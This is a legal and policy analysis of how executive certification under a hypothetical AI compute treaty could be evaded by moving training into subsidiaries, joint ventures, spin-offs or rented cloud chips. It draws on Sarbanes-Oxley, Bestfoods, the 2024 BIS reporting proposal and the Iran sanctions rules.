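# Officer certification of AI treaty compliance and training moved into subsidiaries, affiliates and offshore companies

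## What an executive's certification covers, and how training can fall outside it

An officer certification is a signed statement in which a named executive declares that a company has complied with a rule, and the executive faces penalties if the statement is false. In the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company sign one with each annual and quarterly report. A treaty that limited the training of AI models could also use these certifications. Treaties bind states, so each member state would pass its own law requiring an executive of every AI developer to certify that the company had carried out no forbidden training.

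In training, a developer runs very large amounts of data through specialised chips to set a model's internal numbers, called weights. Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and several AI laws apply above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip in a well-run job sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 would take one chip about 8,000 years, or about 32,000 chips three months.

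A large business is usually made up of legally separate companies, sometimes hundreds. An executive's certification applies only to the companies it covers, known as the covered group. If a company outside that group carries out a prohibited training run, the executive can still sign a true certification.

The rules described here are proposals. As of December 2026, no AI treaty requires certifications from executives or limits training compute. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence obliges the states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Diplomacy in autumn 2026 added neither requirement. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, but that a mechanism for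 Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents had not yet started working. President Trump and President Xi then agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that 128 states agreed in Geneva to work toward an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but made no binding commitments.

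Domestic policy has not introduced executive certification either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described a voluntary American accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but not signed certification by an executive. The idea does appear in a preprint, *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), which argues for changing a system in which AI companies report their own capability claims, safety evaluations and readiness to deploy, with no independent check and no personal liability for misrepresentation. The preprint addresses developers' accountability and does not propose a treaty design.

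The treaty limit also exists mainly in research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries might check that nobody's total training compute passes an agreed threshold. It is mainly concerned with a well-resourced state that cheats, whereas certification works against a company that deceives its own government. Certification has little force when the government takes part in the deception, because that government's prosecutors would have to bring the case.

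### The parts of a certification

The usual model for officer certification is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 302 sets out what executives must certify and how they must prepare to do it, and section 906 makes false certification a crime. Together they show that any certification has to settle which company it covers, what the signer states, what the signer must know, and the penalty.

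In both sections, the company is the "issuer", roughly a company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) because the public can buy its shares or bonds. Section 906, in title 18 of the U.S. Code, requires the issuer's chief executive and chief financial officer, or their equivalents, to provide a written statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements. So the duty falls on these officers because of their posts at one particular company.

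Under section 906, the signers certify in a short statement that the report "fully complies" with the reporting rules and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the issuer's financial condition and results. Section 302, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, has more requirements about process. The signers certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact or misleading omission and the accounts are fair. They accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that carry information up to them. They also certify that they have checked within the previous 90 days that the controls work, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls. The SEC's *Certification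 of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* implemented section 302 by rule.

Section 302 requires the officer to vouch for the report only "based on the officer's knowledge". Under section 906, signing is a crime only if the officer knows that the report does not meet the requirements, so an officer who signs by honest mistake or out of ignorance does not commit the offence.

The penalties in section 906 have two levels:

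| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certifying while knowing that the report does not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| Willfully certifying with the same knowledge | $5 million | 20 years |

A court may impose the fine, the prison term or both. The section does not define the difference between the two levels. American courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the person knew the act was unlawful, so the higher level would require knowledge of the law as well as of the report.

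The section's title refers to the "failure" of officers to certify, but its penalties apply only to people who certify falsely. An executive who refuses to sign commits no crime under that wording, although the company's filing is then incomplete. The crime of false certification is also separate from whatever the report conceals. A treaty law on this pattern would therefore need three rules: a ban on the training itself, a duty to file a certification with a penalty for not filing, and a penalty for filing a false one.

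There is limited evidence that certification works. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) cited a 2006 survey in which 68 percent of auditors said that the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting, and a similar survey in which directors indicated that it had made chief executives more diligent. These surveys record opinions, including those of auditors, who gained work from the Act, and do not measure how much fraud the signatures prevented. One auditor's remark explains how a signature might help. Before the Act, the auditor said, executives found it very easy to claim that they had no part in the accounts and knew nothing about them. That claim is much harder to make after signing, but it becomes easy again if the conduct has moved to a company for which the executive never signed.

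Section 302 tries to stop executives from protecting themselves through ignorance by requiring the signers to design controls that bring them material information about the issuer "and its consolidated subsidiaries". A lower standard of guilt could serve the same purpose. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002*, a law article written soon after the Act, argues for punishing recklessness as well as knowledge. Recklessness here means, roughly, signing in conscious disregard of a serious risk that the statement is false. According to the article, punishing it would make the information more accurate and cheaper to obtain, and do more to restore investors' confidence. For AI training, the change would help where the signer could have checked but chose not to. It would do less where the signer has no right to check, and nothing if the statement were true.

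Consolidated subsidiaries are companies whose accounts are combined with those of the parent that controls them, as if they were all one company. When a chief executive certifies the issuer's financial condition, the figures in the report already include these subsidiaries because accounting rules require it. If a drafter kept the wording of that certification but replaced the financial condition with "the training carried out by the company", it would cover far less, because accountants have no comparable rules for adding up a group's training compute.

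Section 302 also bars an issuer from weakening the legal force of its certification by reincorporating in another country or by any other transaction that transfers its corporate domicile or offices out of the United States. A treaty law could, and probably should, copy this provision almost word for word. But the provision covers only issuers that move. A developer that stays where it is and has a foreign company do the training has transferred neither its domicile nor, on most readings, its offices.

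### Why a separate company leaves a gap

A registered company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. It owns property, signs contracts, hires staff and owes debts in its own name. The classic English case is *Salomon v Salomon* of 1897. Aron Salomon had sold his boot business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords refused to make him pay its debts because he and the company were different legal persons. Most legal systems have a similar rule.

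Businesses use the separation for ordinary reasons. It limits the loss if one project fails and lets a partner invest in a single project, and some countries require a local company before granting a licence. A complicated corporate structure is therefore not a sign of guilt, which is partly why it can be used to hide violations.

A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, owns or controls. A parent can have a parent of its own, and the company at the top of the chain is the ultimate parent. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or a third party controls both, so two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliates. A joint venture is a company with two or more owners, often none with a majority. A shell company is a registered company with little or no business of its own, and people often use one to hide who is acting. Each law defines these terms in its own way,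 so a company can be a subsidiary under one statute but not under another.

By default, a duty on "the company" falls on one legal person. If a developer's subsidiary rents the chips, employs the researchers and launches the job, the run is legally the subsidiary's, not the parent's. The parent's chief executive may have approved the budget and read the results every morning, and can still sign a statement about the parent without committing a crime, because the statement is true. Lowering the standard from knowledge to recklessness or negligence would not make the executive guilty, because all three apply only to false statements.

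The subsidiary's own executive might have to certify instead. That closes the gap only if the subsidiary is in a member state and the law counts it as a developer, so it misses subsidiaries in countries outside the treaty and those too small or too new to qualify. Even when someone at the subsidiary does sign, that person may be a junior manager with a senior title who risks prison for decisions the parent's executives made.

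Moving training to another company is different from hiding it. When a developer trains through an openly declared subsidiary, better detection would not help, because the law as written does not cover the conduct. A broader covered group would address this, but it would do little about a developer that trains in its own name on secretly rented chips. In that case the certification is false, and the difficulty is proving it.

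### Ways of moving a run

The easiest way to move training outside an executive's certification is to use an existing subsidiary. The parent lends it staff and the money for chips, and licenses the training code to it. No new company appears in any register, and the parent can quickly reverse the arrangement if the law changes.

A joint venture requires the developer to give up more, since the partner will want a share of the model and will learn some of the developer's methods. But it also creates doubt about who must answer for the training run, because when two owners hold equal shares, each can treat the venture as the other's to report. An agreement between them may still let the developer manage the venture day to day, even though it owns only half.

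A developer may also run a company by contract while holding only a minority of its shares. The developer might have the right to choose the chief executive, a code licence it can withdraw, or an exclusive deal for chips. A rule that counts only shares would treat the developer as a minority investor, even though it directs the company.

In a spin-off, a business separates part of itself into an independent company, often by giving the new shares to its existing shareholders. Afterwards, neither company has to own any of the other, but one person may still control both. Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, which can let them keep control of both boards while owning a small part of each company. A founder in this position can direct both companies without any contract between them.

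A developer can train a model without owning chips by renting them by the hour from a cloud firm and working remotely from anywhere. If the developer buys through an intermediary, the cloud firm's records show the intermediary. Governments already treat remote access as a way around chip controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. That measure is about national rivalry and wasn't designed to enforce a limit on training, but a developer evading such a limit would exploit the same separation between the company that owns the chips and the company that uses them.

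All five routes change which company does the training, but several companies can also divide a run, each putting compute into one model while staying under the limit. They can work as a relay, in which one company trains the model for a while and passes the weights to the next, or train at the same time on linked sites that keep exchanging updates. Scher and Thiergart warned that simultaneous training could let several modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out one large run together. With the H100-class chips of the earlier calculation, seven such sites would pass 10^26 operations in three months if communication delays did not slow them. Scher and Thiergart expected large runs to happen in a few large data centres as long as no agreement restricted them, but expected evaders to turn to highly distributed training under a ban.

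### The example of companies A to F

This example shows what the certification does not cover. A treaty bars any training run above 10^26 operations that the authorities have not approved. Company A is a developer in a member state. Each year its chief executive signs the statement "Company A carried out no unauthorised training run above 10^26 operations", under penalties like those in section 906. Five other companies may or may not be connected to A.

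| Company | Its connection with A | What A's chief executive would ordinarily know about a run there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | A owns all of it | Nearly everything, since A can replace B's directors and ask for any record |
| C | Foreign joint venture; A and a partner hold 50 percent each, and A runs it | Nearly everything, through the managers A has put there |
| D | A owns 40 percent, appoints the chief executive and supplies the code | A good deal, since the job uses A's code |
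| E | Spin-off in which A holds nothing; A's founder has voting control of both | Possibly nothing |
| F | Unrelated cloud firm that rents chips to a shell company | Nothing, unless someone at A is behind the shell company |

Suppose B trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the limit, without approval, and A's chief executive knows this when signing the certification. The statement is true because it covers only Company A, so signing it is not a crime. If the law had required the executive to certify for "Company A and its subsidiaries", the statement would have been knowingly false, and the executive could have faced up to ten years in prison under a rule like section 906, or up to twenty if a court found the violation willful. Any competent drafter would add "and its subsidiaries".

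They do not settle whether A controls C, of which it owns exactly half, or D, of which it owns two-fifths. That depends on which test the law uses for membership of the group. C's other owner may also be a developer whose chief executive signs a certification, and a badly drafted law could leave C in both groups or in neither. C might not have to certify for itself either, because its home country may have stayed out of the treaty.

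A prosecutor might also claim that A took part in "carrying out" D's run, because A wrote the training code and picked the person who ran the job. The statement A's chief executive signs is too vague to settle this. A drafter could broaden it by adding companies, or by broadening the verb instead, so that the executive certified that A had not "carried out, directed or knowingly assisted" an unauthorised run. The broader verb would cover D whatever A's shareholding, and would also cover B and C if A had lent them staff or code. But "assisted" is a loose word for an offence with a twenty-year maximum sentence, since a developer that openly publishes its training code has in some sense assisted everyone who uses it.

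E is a harder case because A and E are linked only through their founder, and A as a company has no right to see E's records. If the founder is also A's chief executive, the signer knows about E's run, but as the controller of E. If A has hired someone else as chief executive, that person might learn of the run only from the news. Requiring them to certify for E would threaten them with prison over a company they cannot inspect. In that case the founder can inspect both companies but doesn't have to sign for either under a rule that names only A's officers.

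F only rented out chips, perhaps in good faith. The shell company carried out the run, and who is responsible depends on who is behind that company. If A's own staff ran the job and A's money paid for it, a prosecutor has a good argument that A carried out the run and that the certification was false. The certification's wording is adequate in that case, but the evidence is missing, because F's customer file leads only to a name on a register. If a stranger is behind the shell company, A's certification was never relevant, and the treaty has to make someone else responsible for the run.

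Suppose three companies each put 0.4 × 10^26 operations into one model. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, a fifth over the treaty's limit of 10^26 for a single run. Each chief executive certifies that their company carried out no run above the limit. Whether the three statements are true depends on what counts as a "run". If it means the computing that one company does, they are true. If it means all the computing that goes into one model, whoever does it, then there was an unauthorised run, and whether the statements are false depends on whether any one of the companies can be said to have carried it out.

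Suppose the three companies are A, B and C, and the law covers them as one group. A certification that "no company in the group carried out a run above 10^26" would still be true on the narrower meaning. To prevent this, the law would have to make the signer add up the compute behind each model across the group, and no accounting rules exist for that sum. If the three companies are unrelated, no group contains them all. Each signer can honestly state their own company's share, and the signers at B and C may not know how much training the weights had received before they arrived.

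Dividing a training run among companies leaves traces that a change of corporate structure does not. At the same chip speed, each third of the run would keep about 13,000 chips busy for three months, and people in at least two companies must know that weights or updates are passing between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six possible ways of checking compliance, but describes the effectiveness of both as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Each third of the run also meets the paper's definition of large-scale computing, which is thousands of chips in use for several months, so a system in which states declare chips and account for their use would have a chance of noticing all three, whichever companies signed the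 contracts.

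## The case for certifying only the company that trains

The smallest group a certification can cover is one company. On this narrow view, an executive of each company that trains a model signs for that company and no other. In the earlier example, A's chief executive would certify for A and B's for B. A could still get around its certification by training through B, so defenders of the narrow view have to close that gap another way. The first argument for this view concerns what a signer can know.

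### What a signer can know and a prosecutor can prove

A chief executive can order the company's staff to produce the logs of a training job, ask who approved the money for chips, and shut the job down. In practice that authority extends to B but not automatically to D. D's managers might cooperate, but the owners of the other 60 percent may not want them to.

An executive who has to sign for companies like D can refuse, or ask to sign only "to my knowledge". The qualified statement proves little, because someone who knows nothing about D can always make it truthfully. Even without the phrase, an executive who signed in ignorance would not be guilty under a certification modeled on Section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley, so extending it to other companies would add convictions mainly where the signer knew about their training runs. Executives who knew about a run have often helped to arrange it, and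 a law could punish them for that without making them sign for the other company.

Many American companies ask division heads to sign internal statements, called sub-certifications, before the chief executive signs the public one. The division heads have the first-hand knowledge, but the chief executive faces the penalties in section 906. Under the narrow view, the person closest to the training run would certify directly to the government and carry the criminal risk.

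Prosecutors also need to know exactly which companies a certification covers. Under the rule of lenity, American courts resolve serious doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If the covered group includes every company that A "controls", a prosecutor who charges A's chief executive over a run at D has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that A controlled D and that the signer knew D was in the group. A letter from A's lawyers advising that D was outside the group might be enough to defeat the prosecution. A certification that covers one company, identified by its registered name, rules out this argument.

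Under a treaty, certifying only the company that trains also makes certifications easier to check. Police and inspectors can search offices, seize logs and summon witnesses in their own country, but they usually need another state's consent to do so elsewhere. If each member state takes certifications from the companies that are registered or train in its territory, the government that receives a certification can also check it. A's home state could not easily check a certification about a joint venture abroad, and if two states demanded certifications for the same company, their laws might conflict.

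### Bestfoods and the separate company

Company law also supports this position. The leading modern U.S. authority is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the federal government wanted parent companies to pay for cleaning up industrial waste from a chemical plant. The government relied on a 1980 statute known as CERCLA or Superfund, which makes the owners and operators of a polluting site liable for clean-up costs.

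One of the parents was CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods. Waste360's *Are Parents Liable for Subsidiary Sin?* recounts that the trial court held CPC liable as an operator, partly because CPC had chosen the subsidiary's board and appointed its own officials as the subsidiary's officers, and because a CPC official had taken charge of the subsidiary's environmental compliance policy. The appeals court reversed because CPC and its subsidiary had kept separate corporate personalities and CPC had not used the subsidiary for a wrongful purpose.

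The Supreme Court unanimously took a position between the two. It kept the rule that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts, which Justice Souter called a "bedrock principle". But a parent can still be liable in two ways, according to the law firm Venable (1998). A court can disregard the separation between the companies ("pierce the corporate veil") if the owner has misused it, for instance to commit fraud. The parent can also be liable for its own conduct, if it or its agent manages, directs or conducts the activities that cause the pollution. Mondaq's *environmental law bulletin*, written by the law firm that argued the case for Bestfoods, explains that the parent must operate the facility, not just the subsidiary.

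If a court applied the same reasoning to AI, a parent that picked B's directors and approved its annual budget would have operated B, but not the training run. A parent whose own engineers launched and monitored B's training job would have operated the run, and so would count as a company that trains. The narrow view therefore covers more companies than its name suggests. It would still be easy to exploit. The Court presumed that people with posts in both companies act for the subsidiary when they do its business, so a developer could give its researchers a second contract with B at almost no cost.

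Bestfoods is also weaker support than it first appears. It was a civil case about who pays for a clean-up, and the Court relied on the fact that nothing in CERCLA purported to reject the ordinary rule. Congress could reject that rule in another statute, so a law implementing the treaty that expressly covered subsidiaries would not contradict the decision.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

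American regulators drafted something close to the narrow view for AI. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a one-off survey to selected companies in January 2024, and that September it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

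The duty fell on any "covered U.S. person" that carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Acquiring a very large computing cluster also triggered it. BIS defined a covered U.S. person as any of these:

- a US citizen or lawful permanent resident
- an entity organised under the law of the United States or any jurisdiction within it, "including foreign branches"
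- an individual located in the United States

BIS's proposal covered foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries, and the words "subsidiary" and "affiliate" do not appear in it. A branch is an office of the same company, whereas a subsidiary registered in Ireland is organised under Irish law. A developer whose Dublin branch trained a model would have had to report the run. If the developer had registered the Dublin office as a subsidiary, with the same staff in the same building, the subsidiary would have had no duty to report.

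BIS might still have learned of some foreign runs. An American citizen who ran the job in Dublin was also a covered person, though BIS did not explain when an individual, rather than an employer, "conducts" a run. The parent would have had to report a cluster it bought for the subsidiary only if the cluster's theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips, three times as many as a three-month run at the training threshold would need.

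Under the proposal, a company with something to report would have emailed BIS each quarter, and BIS would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, noted that the questions could go beyond the topics in the proposal, which would have given BIS very broad powers to gather information. BIS could presumably have asked a parent about its subsidiaries, but only after a notification, so a developer that did all its large training runs through foreign subsidiaries might never have received a question.

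For seven quarters after a company had something to report, it would have had to send BIS an affirmation for any quarter in which it had nothing to report. These affirmations are the closest the proposal came to a certification. BIS did not require a named officer to sign them, and a company that had never reported a run would not have had to send them. The penalties were also much lighter than those in Sarbanes-Oxley. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that BIS relied on, sets a maximum of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for a willful failure to comply.

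The proposal never took effect. According to a note in the U.S. Code, President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalised, and as of August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* regulations ended just before the section it would have added. Federal policy has since moved toward voluntary disclosure. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that asks developers for early access to certain models and rules out mandatory licensing. So nobody can know whether developers would have moved training runs into foreign subsidiaries to avoid reporting them.

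### Subsidiaries and the Iran embargo

Sanctions offer better evidence, because American companies did use foreign subsidiaries to do what they could not do themselves. The definition in BIS's proposal matches, almost word for word, the definition of a "U.S. person" in the eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), the Treasury's rules on trade with Iran. BIS probably borrowed a standard formula rather than making a new decision about AI companies.

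TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202* (2012), part of a specialist commentary on sanctions law, explains that the basic prohibitions on Iran originally applied to US persons and their foreign branches but not to every company that a US person owned or controlled. A foreign subsidiary could therefore sell to Iran, but in principle it had to do so without any US person taking part. From August 1997, the rules barred US persons from approving, financing, facilitating or guaranteeing a foreign company's deal that would have been illegal for a US person.

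The best-known example is Halliburton, the Texas oilfield services company. Its subsidiary Halliburton Products & Services Limited, registered in the Cayman Islands and managed from Dubai, worked in Iran while the embargo barred the parent from doing so. Press reports in 2004 put its sales there at about $40 million a year. The Treasury began asking about the business in 2001. In July 2004 Halliburton disclosed that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed documents, but prosecutors never announced charges. The company said in January 2005 that it would take no new work in Iran, and in April 2007 that it had completed its existing contracts.

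Congress closed the gap in August 2012 with section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. That December the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, put section 218 into effect by adding 31 CFR 560.215 to the *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*. The rule bars a foreign company that a US person owns or controls from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for an American.

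Owning or controlling a company means holding at least 50 percent of its equity, by vote or value, holding a majority of its board seats, or controlling its actions, policies or personnel decisions in some other way. Because 50 percent is enough, the rule would cover the joint venture, C, if it applied to AI training. "Knowingly" includes having reason to know.

The ban applies to the foreign subsidiary, but if the subsidiary breaks it, the US person that owns or controls the subsidiary can face civil penalties. The wording does not require that owner to have known about the violation. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556* points out that section 560.215 did not change the definition of a US person. So Congress still treated a Cayman subsidiary as a foreign company, separate from its American owner, but made the owner liable for the subsidiary's violations.

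The penalties since then have been settlements between OFAC and parent companies, and the amounts have varied widely. Kollmorgen, a maker of industrial motors, paid $13,381 in 2019 because its Turkish subsidiary had serviced machines in Iran. Berkshire Hathaway paid about $4.1 million in 2020 over its own Turkish subsidiary's sales of cutting tools. 3M paid about $9.6 million in 2023 after its Swiss subsidiary sold material for licence plates to a body controlled by Iran's police. In the Kollmorgen and Berkshire cases, local managers had hidden the trade from the parent.

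Both sides can cite these cases. An executive at Kollmorgen or Berkshire could have certified in good faith, but wrongly, that no subsidiary was trading with Iran, and a law modelled on section 906 would not have punished that. This supports the narrow view's claim about what signers can know. But the civil penalty gave the parent companies a reason to check their subsidiaries without requiring a certification. The penalty's reach is also limited, since TURBOFAC describes Iran as the only programme under the main US sanctions statute that extends most of its prohibitions to foreign subsidiaries in this way.

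Civil penalties alone might work less well for AI training. The sanctions statute caps the penalty for each violation at $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Renting 32,000 chips for three months at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, so a penalty set the same way could reach about $280 million. That would ruin a small company, but a leading developer might treat it as part of the cost of the model.

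### Changing the signers instead of the certification

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that the 2024 proposal left a gap because it defined the signers badly. BIS tied the duty to where a company was organised. A treaty law could tie it to the training instead, so that any company planning a run above the limit in a member state had to file, however new or small it was. Few companies would have to file. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and although the number has probably grown, a regulator could still list them by name and add a subsidiary as soon as it rented enough chips.

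The law could also say who signs at each company. To keep the duty from falling to junior managers, it could require signatures from the person with the power to stop the training run and the person who approved the money. If A's finance chief approved the money for B's run, he or she would be signing for that decision, not certifying for the whole group, and a senior person at A could be prosecuted.

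For subsidiaries abroad, the narrow view relies on other members of the treaty. Halliburton's subsidiary could work in Iran because the United States had imposed its embargo largely alone, and the places where the subsidiary was registered and managed had no equivalent ban. A treaty would put the same limit in each member state's law, and B's home government would take B's certification. This protection depends on which countries join. The Cayman Islands are a British territory, for example, so the United Kingdom would have to extend the treaty to them. A country that stayed out could attract developers for that reason, and a single such country with enough electricity and chips would be sufficient to undermine the limit. A member might also collect certifications and never check them.

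A's chief executive can still certify the parent's own conduct without speaking for anyone else. The wording can come from the ban on facilitation in the Iran rules. The chief executive would certify that A had not carried out an unauthorised run, or approved, financed, facilitated or guaranteed one by another company. If A had paid for B's run, the statement would be false. It would probably also cover C and D, where A supplies the managers or the code, whatever share A owns. A signer can reasonably know whether the statement is true, and it would catch most of the arrangements that a developer is likely to try first.

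Halliburton is a warning because the ban on facilitation was already in force while its subsidiary was working in Iran. Investigators had to find out what the parent had done, and the work ended when the company chose to stop. Training might be easier to trace, because a subsidiary training a frontier model would need the parent's code, researchers and probably its chips, which is more than a subsidiary selling oilfield services needs. But a developer that saw the treaty coming could transfer all of that to B beforehand, along with enough money for several years. A would then have nothing left to approve or finance, so its chief executive could truthfully sign even the broader statement. The treaty would depend on B's signer and on the government of the country where B had settled.

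## The case for certifying the whole corporate group

Under a certification for the whole group, A's chief executive would sign for A, B and every other company in the covered group. The certification would no longer depend on B's signer or B's government. A's own government could prosecute a false statement even if the country where B is based never joined the treaty.

Defenders of group-wide certification argue that the people who control training runs should certify compliance for every company where they have that control. In most large businesses the parent's board divides up the money, one research director assigns the staff, and the companies share the systems that hold code and model weights. B's separate registration determines whom its creditors can sue, but it doesn't change who can order a training run or stop it.

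Delaware charges little more than $100 to register a company, while renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million at the price used earlier. A developer could therefore avoid a certification that covers only the named company by registering a new one in an afternoon and training there. Giving up control is much harder, because a company that A does not really control can keep the finished model.

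Certifying the whole group also covers the case where A moves its code, researchers and money to B before the treaty takes effect. A promise about A's own conduct would still be true, but a promise about the whole group would become false once B's training run passed the limit.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, drew a similar lesson from the spyware trade, where founders and staff often move to new companies once the old ones attract scrutiny. It recommended regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors as a single unit, and applying the same idea to access to frontier AI models. That works for disclosure rules, where mistakes do little harm, but it would be unfair to threaten a chief executive with prison over the conduct of every reseller and investor.

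### Regulating developers as entities

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest argument for aiming AI law at businesses. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They propose that rules for the most powerful AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. They define these developers as corporate entities "or, in some cases, closely related groups of entities".

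Their main complaint about rules for models is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also point to risks that no single model contains. A developer might guard an important algorithm badly. It might also hold a model that can act on its own and a weaker one with dangerous biological knowledge, and the two together would be more dangerous than either alone. If A held one of those models and B the other, a rule that treated the companies separately would miss the combination.

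Their sample law covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect lawmakers to vary the figure. They also raise the obvious objection that a developer could create several companies and divide the spending among them, and they answer it with four existing legal techniques:

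- piercing the corporate veil
- substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies
- the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law, under which companies that share management, operations and ownership can count as one employer
- the tests of common control that banking regulators use

They add that evasion would be especially obvious in this industry because only five to ten American firms were at the frontier when they wrote.

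This reply is weaker than the rest of the paper. The paper's sample definition doesn't mention subsidiaries or affiliates, so on a literal reading a developer that spent $900 million through A and $900 million through B would escape it. A court could pierce the veil or consolidate the companies, but judges use both remedies sparingly and mostly to decide who pays a debt. In a criminal case over a certification, the rule of lenity would make a court reluctant to stretch "the company" to include its affiliates. Even obvious evasion is lawful if the text permits it. The two other tests are more useful because they determine which companies a duty binds, and a drafter can write similar tests into the certification.

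Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for looking at the whole developer also applies to a treaty, though they did not propose a treaty, officer certification or a limit on training. Three American laws show how one person can sign for many companies.

### Consolidated subsidiaries under Sarbanes-Oxley

Under Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, the signing officers' duty to design and check controls extends to the subsidiaries that accounting rules require the parent to consolidate.

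The SEC's rule implementing section 302 made the design more useful as a model for AI. The SEC decided that Congress wanted senior officers to vouch for required non-financial information as well as the accounts, so it told companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures" covering both. A count of training compute is non-financial information. The SEC also fixed the exact words of the certification and barred signers from changing them, even where the change seemed trivial. Under such a rule, an officer certifying AI compliance could not add "so far as I am aware" to a statement that the law made absolute.

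Some issuers have no chief executive. For unit investment trusts, which are funds with no managers, the SEC had staff of the sponsor, trustee or custodian sign the certification if they did work similar to a chief executive's. A treaty law could do the same for a shell company whose only director is a nominee at a registration agent, by requiring a signature from whoever actually directs its computing.

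Under Section 302, an issuer also cannot weaken its certification by moving its legal home or offices out of the United States. Foreign companies that file reports with the SEC because they sell securities to Americans must certify too. In June 2002 the SEC planned to exempt them, but the Act made no distinction between domestic and foreign issuers, and about 1,300 foreign companies were filing annual reports at the time. A developer that reincorporated in Singapore would gain nothing under a treaty law modeled on Section 302, provided the law tied the duty to certify to something the developer wanted to keep, such as access to the member state's chips or customers.

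The boundary of the group is less firm than it appears in the statute. Section 404 of the same Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting in a separate yearly report. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007), a set of staff answers without the force of a rule, sets out the expectation that management will assess every consolidated company, but it allows management to leave out several kinds of company under certain conditions.

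| Company | What management may leave out | What it must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older company, dating from before 15 December 2003, that the parent consolidates only because of special rules on control without votes | Its controls, if the parent has neither the right nor the practical ability to assess them | Disclose the omission and give the company's main figures, such as assets and revenue |
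| Joint venture whose accounts the parent includes in proportion to its share | Its controls, under the same condition | Make the same disclosure |
| Investment that the parent does not consolidate | Its controls | Check how the parent records the investment in its own accounts |
| Business bought during the year | Its controls, for up to a year and in one annual report only | Name the business and show how significant it is |

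These answers concern the section 404 report and do not change who signs under section 302, but they show what regulators concede when signers must answer for companies they cannot inspect. In the earlier example, C could fall under the second or third row, and D would probably fall under the third.

Copying the allowance for new acquisitions into an AI law would be dangerous. A training run at the limit could take only three months, so a developer could buy a company and finish four such runs before the year was up. The condition attached to the allowance is a better model. Management may leave a company out only if it names the company and shows how large it is. An AI certification could likewise require developers to name each excluded company and show how many chips it has.

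The staff answers also cover outsourcing, which for a developer mostly means renting chips. Management remains responsible for assessing controls over outsourced work, such as payroll, but may rely on a report by the outside firm's auditors. The company may not hire its own audit firm to write that report. Similarly, A's chief executive could rely on an independent audit of a cloud firm's usage records without inspecting the data centre.

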